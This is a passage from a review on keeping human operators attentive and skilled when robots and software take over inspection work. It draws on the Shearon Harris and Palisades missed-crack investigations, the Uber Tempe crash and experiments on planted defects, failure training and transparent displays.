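Surgical robots are closer to inspection robots, because the surgeon moves the instruments from a console. Few studies have examined how well people keep this skill. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) notes that recent long-term studies of complex movement have concentrated on skills such as video gaming rather than the fine handling that surgery needs. The experiments on training with assistance are more useful here, because they help show whether a novice acquires the skill at all.

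*Robot-Assisted Surgical Training Over Several Days in a Virtual Surgical Environment* (2021) describes one such experiment, in which 40 novices used a surgical robot's controls to move a virtual ring along a curved wire. For 13 of them, the controls pushed the hand towards the correct path, with more force the further it was from the path. For 15 others, the controls pushed the hand further away, and the other 12 felt no force.

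The later article *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2024) reports that people who trained with guiding forces performed worst on the final day. This supports the guidance hypothesis, which holds that learners come to depend on help that corrects their movements and do worse without it. People who made large errors at first seemed to benefit more from guidance, so it may suit beginners who would otherwise struggle to do the task at all.

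A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025), people who had trained with assistance did better than a control group on four simulated surgical tasks that both groups performed without help. The results come from only four subjects making three attempts at each task, so differences in natural ability could explain them. The two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of help, and neither result is strong enough to settle whether assistance holds novices back.

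The question matters for robots such as the magnetic colonoscope, which novices found much easier to use with assisted steering. Someone who learns only with assisted steering may never learn how the tip responds to the magnet. If the software failed during a procedure, that person would have to use direct control, which the novices found hard even after practice. The colonoscope trial did not test this, because everyone learned direct control first.

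An inspection company could run a better-controlled study of skill fade than a hospital can, because it can use the same kinds of test pieces each time. Technicians would inspect them before the company introduced the software, on the day it switched the software off, and again some weeks later. If their performance had dropped by the second test, a recovery by the third would suggest they had slackened, while a lasting drop would suggest they had lost skill. A second group that never used the software would show how much technicians' performance changes without it.

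The test pieces should be new to the technicians each time, so that they cannot remember where the flaws are. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes a similar follow-up. Twenty people who had learned to demonstrate tasks to a robot came back after about two months without practice and had to teach it unfamiliar tasks. To detect a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of flaws the technicians find, each test would need about 200 flaws, or more if some technicians are much better than others.

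## Accident reports, field studies and interviews

Test pieces and simulators let researchers control what people see, but they leave out many of an inspector's working conditions, such as long shifts and pressure to restart a plant. Accident reports and interviews cover these conditions. The most detailed ones about inspection come from nuclear power plants, where a machine moves the sensor over a component and people inspect the recording afterwards.

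### A missed crack at Shearon Harris

Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, run through the lid of a pressurised-water reactor. The reactor's hot water can slowly crack them. If a crack goes through a nozzle's wall, coolant leaks out and can corrode the lid. A contractor therefore scans the nozzles with an automated ultrasonic probe during refuelling.

In spring 2012 the contractor AREVA scanned the nozzles at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. Its analysts found cracks in four nozzles, and the plant repaired them. A year later the plant asked the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, to review the same recordings before the next refuelling. EPRI found a crack about 6.6 mm long in a fifth nozzle, and the plant shut down to repair it.

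The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent two inspectors to investigate. The NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013) reports that the crack reached about a quarter of the way through the wall and had not leaked. The crack did not appear in any recording before 2012, according to the NRC's *Harris Special Inspection* (2013), so the analysts had only one chance to find it.

Senior examiners from the contractor, the plant and EPRI confirmed that the crack was visible in the 2012 data and said they would expect a qualified examiner to find it. Both analysts who missed it were fully qualified. One had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17, in a cramped and noisy room. The analysts told investigators that these conditions were typical of work during a plant shutdown. The plant's own investigation concluded that the likely cause was either time pressure or too little oversight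 of the contractor.

It is less clear whether the two analysts worked independently. Neither the contract nor the engineering code required them to. The plant's investigators found no hard evidence that the analysts had worked together, but the two sat near each other, and the contractor's analysts gave inconsistent accounts of how they reviewed the data. If the two discussed the signals while reviewing them, the second reading added much less protection.

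For the next examination, in 2013, the plant had four teams analyse the data and kept the teams apart until they had finished. It also planned to limit analysts' working hours and to require independent analysis in its contracts.

The NRC did not consider the lack of a rule requiring independent review a general safety concern, because analysts had found the vast majority of flaws under the existing rules. This argument is weak, since nobody can count the flaws that analysts have not found. At Shearon Harris, the two analysts missed one of the five cracked nozzles. With so few cracks, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from under 1% to about 72%.

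### Eleven years of misread scans at Palisades

In November 2018, workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan saw dried boric acid around one nozzle, a sign that coolant had leaked through it. The contractor, by then called Framatome, had just scanned that nozzle and reported no flaw. When NRC inspectors asked about the scan, the contractor's staff looked again and found a 36 mm long crack that went all the way through the wall. They then found smaller cracks in two more nozzles.

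The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019) says that the cracks were already detectable in recordings from 2007, 2009, 2010 and 2012. It reports seven examinations between 2007 and 2018 in which analysts misread the signals. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc* (2019) lists recordings from eight different years.

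Unlike the analysts at Shearon Harris, those at Palisades saw the signals but misinterpreted them. The nozzles there have unusually thin walls, which had shrunk in places during welding, and the analysts mistook the cracks for the effects of this shrinkage. In its investigation, the contractor identified "misjudgement" as the root cause and listed seven contributing causes.

One was that analysts compared each scan only with the previous one, made about 18 months earlier, and the cracks had hardly changed in that time. Suppose a crack's signal grows by 4% between scans, and an analyst notices only changes of 10% or more. The analyst will never notice the growth by comparing consecutive scans, but will notice it by comparing a scan with the one from three examinations earlier, because the signal will have grown by 12%. A senior examiner from the contractor showed the NRC that a comparison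 over three refuellings would have made the growth at Palisades obvious.

Another cause was training. After the miss at Shearon Harris, where the crack had started on the outside of the nozzle, the contractor trained its analysts to look for outside cracks. The cracks at Palisades had started on the inside, where the contractor's staff had not seen one since about 2002. The analysts had all shown on mock-up nozzles that they could detect inside cracks, but they were not expecting any.

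The contractor also blamed cognitive overload. The procedure at Palisades used six pairs of ultrasonic transducers instead of the usual two, and the uneven walls often required repeat scans, so the analysts had more data to interpret.

The plant's owner, Entergy, thought it had also been a mistake to stop using eddy-current tests, which detect cracks at the surface. The NRC's inspectors did not accept this as a cause, because the ultrasonic method was also qualified to find cracks on the inside. But analysts using the ultrasonic method had misread the cracks for 11 years, and in 2018 the contractor needed eddy-current tests to resolve the doubts about two of the nozzles. A second kind of signal might well have led someone to question the shrinkage explanation.

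The Palisades analysts relied on an earlier interpretation much as people rely on a machine's suggestion, but this was not automation bias because no software was marking flaws for them. Software could easily repeat the error. A program that flags only changes since the last scan would also miss slow growth, and one trained on the analysts' past reports would probably classify these cracks as shrinkage.

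### What ultrasonic examiners say about automated scanning

The two cases led the NRC to commission a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) broke the work into tasks, interviewed seven examiners and reviewed research on how doctors read medical images. In an encoded examination, a motor moves the probe and an encoder records its position.

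A task analysis compares encoded examination of welds with examination by hand. An examiner who holds the probe collects and interprets the signal at the same time, and can immediately go back over a suspicious spot from another angle. In an encoded examination, technicians mount and run the scanner, and an analyst elsewhere reads the data later. The analyst has more views of the weld but depends on the technicians for information such as the angle of the probe.

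Mistakes can arise when people pass on this information. One examiner said crews had more than once set up the scanner the wrong way round, so that it scanned the weld backwards. Crews had also entered the wrong probe angle, which is obvious on some systems' displays but not on others. The probe can also lose contact over a small area, so that a flaw there never appears in the data. People overseeing a robot have to catch these errors, and an analyst who reads every trace perfectly could still miss them.

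The seven examiners had between 10 and 38 years of experience and worked for three of the four main contractors in the United States. Sanquist and Harrison counted how often the examiners mentioned different influences on their work.

| Topic | Comments | Examiners who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience | 29 | 7 |
| How the examiner analyses the data | 28 | 6 |
| Complexity of the task | 25 | 6 |
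| Equipment | 17 | 5 |
| Team cohesion | 15 | 5 |
| Team coordination | 11 | 6 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 5 |
| Workload, stress and fatigue | 7 | 3 |
| Supervision | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |

Long hours, noise and weak supervision came up in the Shearon Harris investigation, but the examiners who were interviewed said little about them. They may have grown used to these conditions, as the Shearon Harris analysts apparently had. The counts also depend on the interviewers' questions, which were specifically about interpreting data. For both reasons, the counts are a poor guide to which influences cause the most errors.

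Two of the examiners had never felt time pressure, but another described plant managers outside the door asking "every five minutes, are you done?" That examiner said a rushed analyst might see a doubtful signal, notice that nobody had reported it before, and dismiss it. Something similar happened at Palisades, although the NRC's account does not mention rushing.

Sanquist and Harrison turned to medicine because they found no research on how people analyse encoded ultrasonic data. In one study of radiologists' errors, the radiologist had simply not seen the finding in 42% of the errors. In another 22%, the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. In 6%, the radiologist had relied too much on an earlier report, as the Palisades analysts did.

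The medical figures also show how a low error rate can hide a high miss rate. In early studies, experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the abnormalities in chest X-rays and wrongly reported one in 2% of normal images. Yet radiologists' overall error rate is usually given as 3.5% to 4%. Both can be true if most images are normal. If *p* is the share of images with an abnormality, the overall error rate is

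0.30*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

This is between 3.5% and 4% when *p* is between about 5% and 7%. A contractor whose analysts classify 96% of nozzles correctly could be missing almost a third of the cracks.

Sanquist and Harrison recommend that two analysts read the data independently, as one contractor already does routinely. They also suggest a quiet room, more practice with sample flaws, regular breaks, and finishing each set of data without interruption. One examiner already starts again whenever somebody interrupts him. Most of the support for these measures comes from medicine and other fields, and the study did not test any of them on ultrasonic analysts. The evidence on fatigue in inspection is mixed. In simulated aircraft inspections, Colin Drury and his colleagues did not find the expected decline in performance over time, though they still advised limiting continuous inspection when flaws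 are rare. Their tests do not show how working 24 days without a day off affects an analyst.

### A list of what could go wrong

Engineers can use failure modes and effects analysis to list how each step of a job might fail before an accident happens. Bertović (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, applied this method to the inspection of canisters for spent nuclear fuel before her experiments on how people check inspection results.

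Between 2009 and 2011 she met experts at SKB in Sweden and Posiva in Finland, the companies responsible for disposing of the fuel. Four or five experts took part for each inspection method, and each analysis took a day or a day and a half. They divided the work into small tasks and asked how each task could fail, what might cause the failure, what would follow, and what was already in place to prevent it.

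The experts identified 68 ways to fail in acquiring data and 90 in evaluating it. In acquisition, a crew might inspect the wrong component, use the wrong scanning settings, or not notice that conditions had changed since calibration. In evaluation, an inspector might open the wrong file, miss a signal, measure it wrongly, or mistake a defect for the normal shape of the part. The 90 came from five analyses covering four methods and the 68 from one analysis of one method, so the totals do not show that evaluation is riskier.

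Bertović paid more attention to evaluation because mistakes there are harder to catch. An inspector who evaluates the data may notice that the scan was poor, but if that inspector misses a defect, there may be nobody later to notice it. At the time, preventing mistakes depended mostly on skill, training, written procedures and, in some cases, a checklist or a second inspection method.

The experts suggested several improvements, including barcode readers to identify components and alarms for areas that nobody has inspected. Bertović examined three of their broader proposals and found that each could create new problems.

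| Proposed remedy | What it should prevent | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Better written procedures | Missed steps and misunderstandings | If they become too detailed, people routinely ignore parts of them |
| A second inspector | Errors by the first | Each may rely on the other, especially in a small company where everyone knows each other |
| Automatic detection and sizing | Missed or wrongly measured defects | Inspectors may accept the results without checking them |

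The list includes mistaking a crack for the normal shape of the part, which happened at Palisades, so the method can anticipate real failures. But a list of 158 possible failures will include many that later happen, and the 2018 article does not rank them by risk, but refers readers elsewhere for a ranking. The experts were developing the inspection methods and had not used them in routine operation, which may be why they said more about equipment and training than about management.

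Bertović acknowledges that the method is also poor at finding combinations of failures. Each contributing cause at Palisades might have been harmless alone. For example, an analyst who compares a scan only with the previous one can still recognise a crack, unless recent training has directed attention to the other side of the wall.

### The Tempe crash

In the nuclear cases, the analysts failed to interpret what a machine had recorded. The best-documented case of a person failing to supervise a semi-autonomous machine while it worked comes from road testing. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

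The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to about 19 minutes | The car drove itself around a set test route |
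| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman but did not recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |
| 0 seconds | The car hit the woman at 39 mph |

By the time the system detected that a collision was imminent, braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

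By a rough calculation, the operator had to notice the woman about 3 seconds before impact to stop in time. The car approached at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres in that time, and then needs about 29 metres to stop if the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The operator looked up with 1 second left, too late even to start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

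The operator first told the NTSB that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones before the crash. The NTSB concluded in its final report that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The difference matters to a company that uses robots because it would need to redesign a distracting display, but a better display would not stop an operator from looking at a phone.

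The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. Fatigue, intoxication and inexperience with the system were not factors.

The video makes this crash better evidence of complacency than a missed failure alone would be, because investigators could see where the operator was looking. Few people would think it sensible to look away from the road for so long in an experimental car travelling at 45 mph. But the video does not show that automation was the reason. People also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and we cannot tell from a single crash whether this operator would have done the same while steering.

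Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which cites Bloomberg. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or told the operator to put the phone away. But two people who share a monitoring task may each check less, as in the experiment described earlier. A second operator is most likely to help if the two have separate jobs, such as one watching the road and the other the display.

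Uber removed other safeguards and left one person to catch the machine's errors. This reliance on the operator is more relevant to inspection than the speed of the crash. An inspection company would do something similar if it turned off the alarm for lost probe contact because of false alarms, then gave the operator a second crawler to watch.

### Robot operators on what they need to know

Interviews can show how operators decide what to pay attention to, which investigators can only guess at after an accident. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews that researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, held with 16 people who regularly work with robots. Three flew semi-autonomous drones to map mines, and four had used ground robots to inspect fruit on mock farms. Others had worked on search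 and rescue, surgery training or aircraft manufacturing.

All 16 agreed that the amount they needed to know changed during a task. Fourteen said it depended on how difficult or critical the task was at that moment, and eight mentioned the number of robots they had to watch. People with several robots said it was better to keep a general picture of the whole job than to follow every robot in detail.

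Senaratne and colleagues use the interviews to distinguish five ways an operator's situation awareness can differ from what the task requires. The examples here apply them to a crawler scanning welds.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Excess | The operator follows every motor reading while the crawler crosses plain steel |
| Incomplete | The operator sees that the crawler has stopped but not why |
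| Inaccurate | The operator thinks the crawler is on weld 12 when it is on weld 13 |
| Late | The operator notices lost probe contact after two metres |
| Lost | The operator never notices the lost contact |

Including excess awareness is useful because an operator who is monitoring motor readings has less attention left for the ultrasonic data, and designers often assume that more information is always better.

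People generally had to know more when a robot had less autonomy, but two participants who had used a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes found the opposite. They had to notice each change and decide whether it was right. When one of them disagreed with a change, he had to "fight for control" by switching back and forth. This may help explain why operators in the simulated office experiment had poorer situation awareness when the robot initiated the switches.

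The operators said they needed to know less when a robot consistently achieved its goals, and five said the same of the later part of a mission, when they knew what to expect. Watching a reliable robot less closely makes sense, but it is also how complacency begins. An operator's feeling that there is little left to know may be a poor guide to when it is safe to stop watching, because the last strip of a weld is as likely to contain a crack as the first.

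The participants described ways they tried to keep up, such as regularly scanning the whole display, slowing the robots down when the work became too much, and relying on sound alerts. Fourteen of them worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their robots' weaknesses better than a technician who receives a finished product would. Participants could also report only the problems they knew about, so the interviews would miss cases where an operator never learned that a robot had needed help.

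### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Accident reports cover failures, so it is easy to mistake ordinary working conditions for causes. The Shearon Harris analysts said their working conditions were typical. If 80% of analysts worked for weeks without a day off during plant shutdowns, about 80% of missed cracks would involve such an analyst even if the schedule had no effect on their work. To show that long hours cause misses, investigators would also need to know how often rested analysts miss cracks. Other research gives good reasons to think fatigue does harm, but the Shearon Harris case adds little to that evidence.

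Hindsight also makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. The examiners who confirmed that the Shearon Harris crack was visible knew there was a crack to find. A fairer test would hide the 2012 recording among dozens of others and ask qualified analysts to read them all. If one in five missed the crack, the signal would be hard enough that a good analyst might overlook it. If almost nobody missed it, fatigue or distraction would be a more likely explanation. EPRI's discovery is closer to such a test because its reviewers were looking through all the data, but it shows only that one careful review could find the crack.

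It is difficult to tell which of several causes mattered most. The contractor at Palisades identified eight, and the plant's owner had a different list. Each also had a reason to prefer some explanations. A contractor might rather blame an unusual nozzle than its analysts' habits, and a plant owner might rather blame the contractor than its own supervision. The NRC's reviews provide a check on this, but its inspectors also knew the outcome of the failure when they judged it.

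Failures are hard to count. Palisades could count as one misjudgement that analysts repeated for 11 years, as three missed nozzles, or as seven or more failed examinations. A failure rate also requires the number of examinations or hours of operation in which something could have gone wrong, and companies rarely publish these figures. Two missed cracks might be excellent performance over thousands of nozzles but poor performance over a few dozen.

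Successful catches seldom appear in any public record. If one analyst spots a crack that another has missed, they correct the result and the inspection goes on. Companies could learn a lot by recording these disagreements, because two independent analysts provide a way to estimate how many flaws both have missed. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

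total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

The estimate relies on the second analyst being equally likely to find flaws the first analyst found and flaws the first missed. Suppose the first finds 45 flaws, the second finds 40, and 36 of these are the same. The estimated total is 45 × 40 ÷ 36 = 50. Together they have found 45 + 40 − 36 = 49, so they have probably missed about one.

The estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to miss the same flaws. At Palisades, successive analysts mistook the same cracks for weld shrinkage until a visible leak revealed the error, and the formula would not have shown that they had missed anything.

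## Tests of ways to keep the operator attentive and practised

A company that gives inspection work to a robot can try to protect oversight by changing how it assesses and trains operators, how it divides the work, or what operators see on the screen. The table describes the most realistic test of six such remedies.

| Remedy | Who took part | With a robot? | How long | Effect on the workload saving |
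|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual feedback | Trainee inspectors | No | One week | Small |
| Planted defects | Airport screeners | No | Four years | Small if few, large if many |
| Failures during training | Students | No | Training and test on one day | Operators check more |
| Handing the task back | People in a flight simulation | No | Three 30-minute sessions | Lost while the person does the task |
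| Displays that explain the machine | Mostly students and other non-experts | Mostly simulated unmanned vehicles | Controlled experiments | Small |
| Workload sensing | Volunteers | Yes, in assembly | Short experiments | Depends on what the system does with the estimate |

### Individual accountability and feedback

People may put less effort into a shared task because nobody can tell who did what. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much this can reduce checking. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system reported on the plant's reaction chambers 144 times, and participants could verify each report by opening two readings.

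People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those who believed a partner was also checking fully checked only 85. Two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked 112 reports independently of the other, the pair would have covered 137, or 95% of the total (1 − (32 ÷ 144)²).

In the 2018 experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, this loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and having two people then helped. Participants were to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough. The effect may wear off in a company that never gives the feedback.

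In an experiment cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), filming people improved their detection overall but did not remove the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Showing people where they had looked did not improve their performance in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, even though eye-tracking studies attribute over a third of radiologists' misses to not looking at the area around the cancer.

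Inspectors may gain more from learning which flaws they missed. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, tested this with nine people on an advanced NDT course. They inserted ultrasonic signals from three cracks in a steel weld into clean images at random places, and varied the signals' strength to imitate cracks of other sizes. Everyone took a first test of 150 images. During the week, one group practised with a version that showed their hits, misses and false calls after each image, and the other practised without this feedback.

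Each person's score was the crack size at which the researchers could be 95% confident that the person found at least 90% of cracks. A simple rule that flagged every signal above the noise scored 3.75 mm, and most trainees did better on their first test. By the end of the course, three of the four people who received feedback had improved markedly. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones.

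Practice could explain much of this, because people in the feedback group each completed three or four full tests, while those in the other group completed only one or two. The researchers also did not penalise false calls, and had to exclude one person who made 1,290 of them. The result is still encouraging, since Virkkunen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inspectors' reliability does not improve through ordinary work. Such work gives inspectors little feedback because nobody knows where all the flaws are.

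### Planted defects

People miss rare targets more often, so a company can insert known flaws into the data to make flaws less rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when 1% of the mammograms showed one, but found the same cancers when half of them did.

Airports already use threat image projection to keep screeners attentive and practised. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

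Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 professional screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained one. The researchers wanted to know how many projections an employer needs before it can tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r* and becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

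*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

An average of 125 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Using 214 projections would give 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. A technician who reviews 500 weld sections a day, 3% of them with a planted flaw, would reach 214 in about 14 working days. With planted flaws in 1% of sections, it would take about 43 days. Both estimates are based on the assumption that technicians differ from one another about as much as screeners do.

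The scores also predicted which screeners would find real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

The analysis is good evidence that planted threats measure screeners' skill, but not that they improve it, because there was no comparison group of screeners who worked without them. Screeners detected more of the planted threats over the four years, but they may have come to recognise the stored images.

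Some projected threats also look artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 projections to 83 professional screeners. About one in six looked artificial, but the effect on scores was small. The researchers estimate that without badly aligned threats, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

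#### Whether planting improves detection

Laboratory experiments test this more directly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short blocks in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners also detected more after a block with many threats. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the benefit of such a block fades within a few dozen images.

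Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 more images with a T, along with feedback, raised detection about as much as a separate block did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. With either method, students took about 8% longer to decide that an image had no T.

In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that planting targets helped people find other targets only if they resembled the planted ones. The benefit seemed to come from making such targets appear more common, and feedback alone did not explain it. An inspection company would therefore have to plant every kind of flaw that matters. At Palisades, where training had already led analysts to expect cracks on the outside of the nozzles, planting only outside cracks could have made them even less likely to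 recognise the inside ones.

Chen and Howe asked whether one reader with planted targets could replace two readers without them. In their more realistic experiment, people searched for blurred ovals that stood for tumours. Planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, so people were more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, although with only 14 initial readers they could have missed a modest improvement. Greater willingness to report may still be useful where a second scan is inexpensive and a missed crack is dangerous.

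The cost depends on how many flaws the company plants. To raise the share of images with a flaw from *p* to *q*, it must add

(*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

flawed images for each real one. Chen and Howe raised the share from 4% to 44%, which takes 71 extra images for every 100 real ones and would use up much of the time that software saves. Going from almost none to 3% takes only about three.

To keep people checking a robot's work, the software should leave many of the planted flaws unmarked, because planting only marked ones would reward people for accepting the marks. Telling people which flaws are planted is also risky. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it did not add a threat. A technician could likewise dismiss a real crack after learning that it was not planted.

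### Letting operators experience failures in training

Operators can easily forget a warning that software can fail if the software then works perfectly throughout training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience failures. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system, though the researchers later excluded one of them. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair.

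All participants were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid reported all ten faults to one group but missed two of the ten for the other. The experimenter made sure the second group learned of both misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last fault.

| | Only warned | Experienced misses in training |
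|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The first time the aid failed, the group that had already experienced misses did much better than the group that had been warned about them. By the second time, the warned group had also experienced a miss and did almost as well. An inspection company would much prefer its operators to experience their first miss in training.

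The training did not make participants less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 74% carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of these participants had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which used wrong diagnoses in training, found the opposite pattern, in that participants then checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

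Operators therefore seem to learn to distrust one function at a time. Training for tank crawler operators would need to include a crack that the software does not mark, one that it labels as weld geometry, a lost probe contact and a skipped strip. Even that may not be enough, because the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

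In the experiment, participants who had experienced misses opened about 32% more readings per minute, which offset some of the effort the aid was meant to save. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it does not show whether the extra checking would last through months of work with software that almost never fails.

### Hiding the machine's marks at first

Software can hide its marks until the technician has examined the scan and recorded an answer. The technician then sees the marks and can revise that answer. This keeps the first search free of automation bias, although the technician may still accept a wrong mark when revising.

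Suppose the technician and the software each find 90% of flaws, independently of each other, and the technician accepts 95% of the software's correct marks on flaws missed in the first search. Together they find 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 98.6% of the flaws. If the technician becomes less attentive and finds only 80% in the first search, they still find 97.1% together. If the technician examines only what the software has marked, they find 81%.

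In the circuit board experiment and Bertović's test of software, people saw the machine's findings from the start, so neither shows how well delayed marks would work. Hiding the marks at first may not prevent social loafing, because the technician knows they will appear later. In one of the mammography experiments mentioned earlier, people detected less when they merely expected AI support.

The method gives up most of the time saving, since the technician has to search every scan in full and then review the marks. A company could hold back the marks on one scan in ten and keep about nine-tenths of the saving. Technicians would notice when the marks were missing, though, and might work harder on those scans than on the rest. The company could still compare their first answers with the software's to estimate how many flaws both had missed.

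### Handing the task back and practising by hand

Another option is to switch the automation off for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A third group left it to the automation throughout.

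All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did 10 minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterwards, even though the automation was running again. The manual work took 10 of the 90 minutes, so a company that did the same would keep about eight-ninths of its workload saving. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, which was too soon to show how often an operator would need one.

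Giving the extra work only to people who are monitoring poorly spares the good monitors, but the company has to measure how well each person is doing. In inspection, it could do this by planting defects and checking who finds them. A fixed schedule is simpler and doesn't require this measurement.

Scheduled manual practice is meant to preserve a skill the operator may need months later. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual work in every shift. For inspection, unaided work on ordinary scans may not provide enough practice. If 1% of weld sections have a flaw and a technician reads 50 sections a day without software, there will be an average of one flaw to find every two days, and nobody will point out a miss. A set of images with known flaws, like the one Virkkunen and colleagues used, provides far more practice in an hour and can include feedback.

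The colonoscopy studies are the closest long-term evidence from professionals, though none tested a practice schedule. Physicians in Poland and Japan kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Regular unaided work therefore does not always prevent a decline, particularly if the cause is reduced effort.

Practice should also cover more than steering, because the airline pilots in the 2014 simulator study had more trouble with navigation than with controlling the aircraft by hand. For example, a crawler operator could practise locating the crawler from its camera picture alone. Half an hour of this each week would take about 1% of a 40-hour week.

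### Displays that show what the robot is doing and why

Researchers call a system transparent if its display shows the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. More than half had a military setting, often with simulated drones. The reviewers count four experiments with expert participants, but the experts in two of these were car drivers. The other two used airline pilots and licensed nuclear operators.

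The benefit depended on what the participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Main results | Closest inspection task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the machine's proposals | 6 | Often better decisions, with no change in workload | Confirming marked flaws |
| Supervise and take over when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, often with less workload | Supervising a crawler |
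| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern, and little measurement of performance | Watching an autonomous round |

The first row is the most encouraging for oversight because several of its experiments measured whether people rejected wrong proposals as well as whether they accepted correct ones. If the finding carries over to inspection, software that shows which part of an echo caused it to mark a possible crack should help a technician judge that mark, but it would not help the technician find cracks the software has not marked.

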